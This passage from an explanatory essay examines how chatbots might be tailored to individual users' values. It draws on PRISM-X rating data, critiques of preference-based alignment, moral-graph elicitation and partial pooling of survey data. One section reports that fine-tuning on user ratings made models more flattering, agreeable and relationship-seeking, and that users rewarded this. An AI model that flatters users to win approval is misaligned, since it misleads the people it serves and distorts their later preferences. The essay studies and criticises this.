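The success of the pooled model supports the first explanation. If participants had wanted opposite things, training on all their ratings together should have helped few of them. But Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight on length varies across people, with an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17, in units of the spread of each person's ratings. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9 percent of people would prefer shorter answers, other things being equal, and another 9 percent would reward length more than twice as strongly as the average person.

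The second explanation has more direct support. The researchers divided each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the person's weights from each half. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. On its own, this could mean that people have no stable tastes.

To check, they simulated participants whose tastes differed by known amounts. When the differences were as large as those they had estimated, the correlation was 0.044 for length and lower for the other features. Even when the differences were twice as large, no correlation exceeded 0.133. Six conversations would therefore reveal almost nothing about a person's weights, even if those weights were real and stable.

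If three conversations give a reliability of 0.044, the usual formula for how reliability grows with more data gives a rough estimate of 65 conversations to reach 0.5, and more than a hundred for any of the other features. A daily user has 65 conversations in about two months, but few people would rate up to four answers in each one.

People's judgements are also inconsistent, which limits how accurately anything can predict them. In PRISM-X, participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and they ranked their highest-rated model first only 69 percent of the time.

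The lack of data therefore better explains why researchers could not recover individual tastes, while shared tastes explain why pooled training worked so well. Neither result shows that people's values are alike, because most of the features Chen and colleagues measured concern style, and none records which side an answer takes in a moral argument. Two people could both like long, well-organised answers and disagree about what they should recommend.

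### Ratings reward flattery

Learning from people's ratings can also teach a model to flatter them, and more data would not solve this problem. Compared with the other two models in PRISM-X, the fine-tuned models were more flattering, more specific, and more like a friend than a tool. Another AI model scored conversations from 1 to 10 on each of these traits, and participants gave higher ratings to conversations with higher scores.

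| Trait | Increase with fine-tuning | Rating points per unit of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Flattery and undue agreement | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The two fine-tuned models received ratings about 6.9 points higher, on average, than the other two. If the traits caused the ratings, specificity would explain about a third of this advantage, and flattery and relationship-seeking together about a quarter. These figures are rough because the traits only correlate with the ratings, but they suggest that part of the advantage came from a more pleasing manner rather than better service.

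A chatbot trained this way might praise the Russian woman's essay when she needs to hear that its second argument is weak. She might well rate the praise higher at first and regret it when she got her mark. Kirk and colleagues warn that such training strengthens behaviour that people reward in the short term, and cite research linking flattering AI to less considerate behaviour and relationship-seeking AI to emotional attachment. National surveys avoid this particular bias because respondents aren't reacting to a model that flatters them.

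### People prefer to be asked

Participants in PRISM-X also rated six ways of adapting an AI to its users on usefulness, comfort and how much control they would have. Methods that rely on people's explicit input, such as asking what they want or having them rate answers, averaged 74.2 out of 100. Methods that infer preferences without asking, from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological profiles, averaged 52.5. Inferring a user's values from her country is a method of this second kind. The gap may be smaller among the general public, because these participants had twice volunteered for a study in which they stated preferences and rated answers.

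What people say they want from an AI also seems fairly stable. When participants saw their 2023 instructions for how an AI should behave, 92 percent agreed that these still represented their preferences. Seeing their own words probably encouraged them to agree, and 47 percent changed something when they had the chance, though usually only slightly. A chatbot could therefore save a user's instructions for a long time if it let her correct them.

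A written profile is a poor substitute for asking the person again. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using their demographics, their instructions and their account of their values. Even when GPT-4o was shown the participant's conversations with the four models, it picked the participant's favourite only 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by guessing. When it held its own conversations with the models instead, it picked the participant's favourite 32 percent of the time.

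### Why a preference is not a value

Some researchers object to aligning AI with preferences at all, whether stated or revealed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a preference ranks two options but doesn't include the reason for the ranking. Suppose two people prefer the same answer about abortion, one because it is honest and the other because it is kind. They will disagree about an answer that is honest but unkind, and a model that has learned only their shared choice can't predict that.

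Training on choices usually assumes that people pick the better option most of the time, with some noise. For two answers, A and B, the standard formula is:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U_A − U_B)))

U is how much the person values each answer, and β is how consistently they choose. If someone picks A 75 percent of the time, β(U_A − U_B) is about 1.1. If they pick each answer half the time, it is zero, and the formula treats them as valuing both equally.

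But people may also split their choices because they can't compare the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. Pollsters gave Russians a similar choice, between a good democracy and a strong economy. A Russian who couldn't compare the two might still have picked one, and that answer would look the same as a firm preference.

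Preferences also change, and not always for the better. People come to want what is available to them, and an AI that maximises their current preferences may have an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. If a flattering chatbot teaches its users to expect praise, their later ratings partly measure the chatbot's influence.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose AI should meet the standards of a good assistant rather than maximise learned preferences. It should admit uncertainty about what a person wants, help with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and respect both the values behind a request and the interests of other people. They accept that maximising learned preferences can be reasonable in narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, and that an assistant still has to learn what each user prefers. Under their proposal, the assistant would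 use what it learns to decide how to help, rather than treat it as a score to maximise.

The proposal leaves open who decides what a good assistant does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, but people may disagree about them as much as about values. An assistant that challenges its user might seem honest to one person and rude to another.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also criticizes current training methods for treating preferences as static and the same for everyone. The PRISM-X results partly answer this criticism, since people's instructions changed little in two years and pooled training served most of them well. But those results concern how a chatbot should behave, and people may disagree more about questions such as abortion.

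### Asking for values directly

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that there are infinitely many pairs of options a researcher could ask a person to compare, so choosing which to use requires a theory of values. One alternative is to ask people what matters to them in a particular situation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed a method that does this and then combines the answers.

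They define values as the things a person pays attention to when making a choice, leaving out those that are only a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open and wants one where they can talk intimately, but only the wish to talk intimately reflects a value. They intend the definition to capture something more specific than words such as "freedom" and slogans such as "abortion is murder", which give a model little guidance.

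In their trial, 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics, each chose one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The method had three steps:

1. **Interview.** A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked what the AI should pay attention to when answering. If participants gave a slogan, it asked about choices they had made themselves or about people they admired. It then summarised their answers on a "values card", which they could edit.
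2. **Comparison.** GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second.
3. **Ranking.** The arrows formed a network called a moral graph. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that itself ranks highly.

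One card for the abortion question was about whether the AI could help the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience, and another was about whether it could encourage her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. A model could follow either of these more easily than it could follow "tradition" or "autonomy".

Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 percent finished with a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1 percent felt the process had represented them well, and 89 percent thought the graph was fair even if other people's values ranked above theirs. One value, from someone with experience of the decision about abortion, ranked at the top under PageRank but slightly lower in a simple vote count.

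This is much more agreement than one would expect on such divisive subjects, but the method may have produced some of it. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write the stories to make each change of values seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. A good storyteller might have persuaded the same people to accept the opposite change. Participants also judged the process soon after discussing their views with an attentive chatbot, so their satisfaction may have the same weakness as the ratings in PRISM-X.

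The ranking also assumes that judgments of wisdom carry over from one comparison to the next. If people think B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, PageRank gives C some credit over A, even if nobody compared the two. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for this assumption over one step but say it needs more research. They leave training a model on the graph to future work, so the trial doesn't show that such a model would give people better answers.

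Participants also endorsed values that came from a different question about as often as values from their own (38.3 versus 38.2 percent). The researchers take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. But a value that suits both a question about homework and one about rioters' weapons may be too general to settle either.

For an individual user, the card is more useful than the graph. The graph would steer a chatbot towards the values that most participants found wisest, so someone with unusual values could again get an answer that suits other people. A card records what the user said, in terms specific enough to act on. Before helping with the Russian woman's essay, a chatbot could ask her about a time when her country's politics affected a choice she made, and what mattered to her then. Her answer might show that she cares most about being able to criticise officials without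 fear, and she could use that in the essay as a reason for valuing democracy.

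## Can survey data and evidence about one person be combined?

A developer can combine survey data with evidence about one person if both measure the same thing. The standard method is partial pooling, in which the estimate starts at the average for the person's group and moves towards her own data as it accumulates. A national average is usually only a slightly better starting point than a worldwide one, and its advantage almost disappears after a few informative observations of the person.

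### How partial pooling works

The textbook chapter *Multilevel linear models* explains the method with measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses in 85 Minnesota counties. Lac Qui Parle County had the highest average, but only two houses there had measurements. Taking that average at face value would probably exaggerate how unusual the county is, and using the state average instead would ignore the two houses. Partial pooling gives a figure in between. For a chatbot, the user takes the place of the county, and observations of her take the place of the houses:

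estimate = group mean + w · (own mean − group mean)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

- The group mean is the average for the person's group, such as her country.
- The own mean is the average of n observations of the person, such as her answers or choices.
- τ² (tau squared) is the variance of people's true positions around the group mean.
- σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of single observations around one person's true position, which is noise.
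- w is the weight on the person's own data. It is 0 when there are no observations and approaches 1 as they accumulate.

Suppose that τ² is 0.85 and σ² is 2. A τ² of 0.85 is the variance left within countries if people's true positions have a total variance of 1 worldwide and 15 percent of it lies between countries. A σ² of 2 means that a single observation, such as one remark in a conversation, is mostly noise.

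For example, on a scale of how much people value democracy over prosperity, the world average might be 0 and the Russian average −0.4. The first observation of the Russian woman from the opening example is 1.0, which is 1.4 above the Russian average. The weight on this observation is 0.85 / 2.85, or about 0.30, so the estimate for her is −0.4 + 0.30 × 1.4, or about 0.02.

*Bayesian measures of explained variance and pooling in multilevel (hierarchical) models* (Gelman and Pardoe, 2004) also gives the variance that remains in such an estimate, which is w · σ²/n in this notation. The table compares the square root of this variance, the typical error, with the error from using only the person's own data and the error from pooling towards the world average instead of the national one.

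| Observations | Weight on own data | Error, own data only | Error, pooled with world average | Error, pooled with country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no estimate | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.41 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Adding survey data to evidence about one user helps a great deal when there are few observations of that user, but most of the benefit comes from having data on other people, whatever their country. After three observations, knowing the user's country reduces the error by only about 3 percent.

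A person's own data outweigh the group's once the number of observations, n, exceeds σ²/τ², which is 2.4 here. The simulations based on PRISM imply a much higher threshold, about 65 conversations, for a person's preference for long answers.

### What has to be true for it to work

Above all, the survey and the observations have to measure the same thing on the same scale. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) state a similar condition in *Agentic-Priors* for predicting a new user's choices from other people's. Those other people must come from a population with the same preferences and must have done a comparable task. Answering the WVS and rating chatbot answers are not comparable tasks. For example, a survey answer about democracy doesn't measure whether someone wants a chatbot to argue her side.

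A developer could still use the survey if the attitudes it measures were correlated with what people want from a chatbot, but the survey would quickly become less useful as that correlation weakened. Suppose that country accounts for 15 percent of the variation in how much people value democracy, that valuing democracy correlates at 0.3 with wanting a chatbot to argue for it, and that country affects what people want only through how much they value democracy. Country would then account for 0.3² × 15 percent, or about 1.4 percent, of the variation in what people want. Knowing a person's country would reduce the typical error in predicting what they want by less than 1 percent.

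The other assumptions are easier to check. Observations have to be independent, so five remarks about the same news story in one conversation shouldn't count as five observations. The user has to belong to the group, and τ² has to reflect how much that group's members differ, so a deeply divided country needs a larger τ² than one where people agree. The formula also works best when people's positions roughly follow a bell curve, because in a country with two opposed camps the average may describe almost nobody.

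Arcanjo and colleagues tested group data as a starting point for predicting individual choices in seven sets of choices, including train journeys, cars, beer and credit cards. Before seeing any of a person's choices, a model fitted to other people's choices on the same task predicted 46 to 74 percent correctly, compared with 22 to 51 percent for a model with no information. The gap narrowed as the person's own choices were added. Adding facts about the person changed the first model's accuracy by less than two percentage points in five of the seven sets, but raised it by seven or eight points for journeys in London and for beer, where the facts included whether the household had a car and which beer the person usually bought. Facts so closely related to the choice are probably more useful than general ones such as age.

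The researchers also asked a language model to guess each new user's preferences. By their main measure, its guesses were about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people on the same task. A chatbot developer might therefore learn more by asking a few dozen of its own users what they want than by adapting the WVS, even though the WVS has tens of thousands of respondents.

Data from other people can also show which preferences go together. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, learned these links from complete profiles of how people want an AI to answer, including the level of detail and tone. Their system then asks each new user five questions, choosing each one based on the previous answers, and infers the rest of the profile. The AI's resulting answers matched users' preferences 80.8 percent of the time, against 68.5 percent for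 a model trained by trial and error to ask questions. The users were simulated, so real people may be harder to predict. The method also depends on strong links between preferences, and answers to the cultural map's questions appear to be only weakly linked within a country.

### Predicting a person's remaining survey answers

The condition that both sources measure the same thing is met when a researcher uses some of a person's survey answers to predict the rest. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) introduced IndieValueCatalog for this purpose, which turns the answers of 93,279 WVS respondents to 253 questions into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death".

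For each of 800 people, the researchers hid the answers to 39 questions, three from each of 13 subjects, and repeated the test with different questions. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted which side of a question the person took, such as agreement or disagreement. Guessing at random would be right 45.4 percent of the time.

| Method | Information about the person | Correct |
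|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | Demographic facts | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o | 200 of their other answers | 63.5% |
| Most common answer worldwide | None | 65.0% |
| Answer of the most similar respondent | 200 of their other answers | 69.8% |
| Most common answer among similar respondents | 200 of their other answers | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on survey answers | 200 of their other answers | 74.7% |

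Given 200 of a person's answers about their values, GPT-4o did worse than a method that ignored the person and gave the world's most common answer. GPT-4o made poor use of useful information, since a method that looked up respondents with similar answers scored almost nine points above that baseline. On a harder version that required the exact answer, GPT-4o did better with demographic facts (40.7 percent) than with the 200 answers (35.6 percent).

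The lookup itself combines survey data with personal evidence. A group of similar people was a better guide than the single most similar person, for the same reason that pooling is better than relying on two houses in Lac Qui Parle County. Demographic facts were much less useful than answers. A small model trained and tested on demographic facts alone got 67.4 percent, about two points above the worldwide baseline.

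*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by hiding all of a person's answers on one subject, such as religion, so that a model couldn't infer belief in God from belief in heaven. Language models summarised the person's remaining answers subject by subject, as a sociologist might. With these summaries, a simulated person gave roughly the right answer 57.4 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent when the profile listed statements as IndieValueCatalog does. The gain was 13.7 points in Britain but only 0.1 in Egypt. Removing the demographic facts lowered the 57.4 percent figure to 54.8 percent. *ExpertIVS* compared its method only with other uses of language models, so it may not beat predicting the most common answer either.

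*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared language models with a simple baseline. Four models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.6, were given each person's country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement, and asked to predict that person's answer to one of 16 WVS questions. The models were right 17 to 25 percent of the time. A table of the most common answers among similar people, built from other respondents, was right 39 percent of the time. A developer who has the survey data should therefore use it to calculate the initial estimate of a user's values, rather than ask a language model for one.

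### Personas built from individual respondents

Researchers can also use individual records to simulate a whole country. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (May 2026), Axel Abels and colleagues take a real respondent's answers to the ten questions behind the cultural map and turn each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". Together, these sentences form a persona that a language model adopts to answer other WVS questions. To simulate Moldova, Abels and colleagues build personas from a sample of Moldovan respondents and average the model's answers.

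They tested this on 35 questions in ten countries, nine of which lie at the edges of the map. For most combinations of model and country, the simulated averages were closer to the real ones with value-based personas than when the model was given only a country's name or demographic facts. The improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana, which probably contribute little to the models' training data. Adding nationality to a value-based persona changed the results only modestly, which suggests that the ten answers already provided much of the same information as the country's name.

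The sentences worked better when worded to prevent stereotyping. For example, a description of someone who opposes homosexuality should not imply that the person is conservative on every issue.

Even with personas, the simulated answers varied too little, so the researchers spread them out with this formula:

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) · e^(β·r_k)

Here p_k is the model's probability for option k, r_k is that option's number on the scale, and q_k is the adjusted probability. Setting T above 1 spreads the answers out, and β keeps their average the same. With T at 2, probabilities of 10, 80 and 10 percent on a three-point scale become roughly 20, 60 and 20 percent. This makes the simulated population look more like the real one by making each persona's answer less certain, but it doesn't show who holds the minority view.

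Abels and colleagues aimed to reproduce a population's answers, and they say that their results do not imply accurate predictions for individuals. Averages can be right even if the personas are wrong, because one persona's error can cancel another's. Researchers could check the personas one by one, since the WVS records contain each respondent's real answers to the test questions. But even a persona that passed this check would describe only how someone answers a survey, not what they want from a chatbot.

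### Who pays for a group-based starting point

Partial pooling is more accurate on average, but less accurate for the people who differ most from their group. If people's positions follow a bell curve, pooling gives a larger expected squared error than a person's own data alone when that person is more than √(1 + 1/w) standard deviations from the group mean. With the numbers above, that describes about 4 percent of people after one observation, 10 percent after three and 12 percent after six. Each observation lowers the average error but also shrinks the benefit of pooling, so that benefit outweighs the error from being pulled towards the group for fewer people.

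Pooling also creates systematic errors, because it pushes the estimates for everyone in a minority in the same direction, while noise in a person's own data is as likely to push the estimate one way as the other. About 17 percent of Russians preferred a good democracy to a strong economy. For nearly all of them, a chatbot that started from the national average would underestimate how much they value democracy. This is worse than random error of the same size if dissenters keep getting answers written for the majority as a result.

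How long this lasts depends on how much the chatbot learns about her. If the woman's true position is 1.0, the chatbot's estimate will on average be about 0.4 after three observations, 0.6 after six and 0.9 after thirty. For someone who uses the chatbot rarely, or deletes her history for privacy, the estimate stays near the national average. Even for someone with a long history, it can start from the national average again when she raises a new subject, as Bose and colleagues point out. And if the chatbot never discusses democracy because it predicts she isn't interested, it will not collect the evidence that would correct that prediction.

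Language models can make this worse by exaggerating what a group label implies. In the study by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, political views accounted for about 10 percent of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers. This is compatible with the earlier finding that models underestimate differences between societies, because a model can shrink the variation within countries by a larger proportion. Suppose 12 percent of the real variation lies between countries and 88 percent within them. If a model halves the distances between countries, the first part falls from 12 to 3, because variation is measured in squared distances. If the model also cuts the second part from 88 to 3, country accounts for half of the remaining variation.

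Accuracy also varies between demographic groups, which an overall score doesn't show. In Jiang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both predicted 63.7 percent of answers correctly, but GPT-4o's accuracy varied about one and a half times as much between groups as Llama's.

A chatbot that uses no group average still needs some initial assumptions about a user's values. If it relies on its defaults, it may suit Finns better than Jordanians, as GPT-4o's answers to the map's questions did. Starting from a national average can therefore be fairer than using those defaults, especially when the user can see and correct it. A developer could have the chatbot state the assumption plainly, such as "I'm assuming you would put the economy first, because most people in Russia do", and let the user remove it.

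Her correction also has to count for more than an ordinary observation. If the chatbot treated her first correction as an ordinary remark, with a σ² of 2, the estimate would move only 30 percent of the way from the national average to what she said, compared with 89 percent for a σ² of 0.1. When she is entitled to decide something, such as which side her essay should take, her instruction should replace the estimate.

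### A team with a survey and three conversations

Suppose a team has Russian survey data on how much people value democracy over prosperity, and the woman has had three conversations that bear on the same question. The national average is −0.4, and the three conversations average 1.0. With the numbers used above, the weight on her own data is 0.56:

estimate = −0.4 + 0.56 × (1.0 + 0.4) ≈ 0.38

The pooled estimate has a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.82 for her conversations alone and 0.92 for the national average alone. But its 95 percent range runs from about −0.8 to 1.6, which is too wide to show whether she is above or below the world average.

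Asking her directly would be quicker than waiting for more conversations. If her answer had a σ² of 0.5, it would be as informative as four more conversations. The chatbot should therefore ask which side she wants to argue before drafting the essay, and follow her answer. For the essay's length, the WVS is no help and three conversations provide almost no evidence. The team should start with what its other users prefer, the source of most of the gain in PRISM-X, and change the length as soon as she asks.
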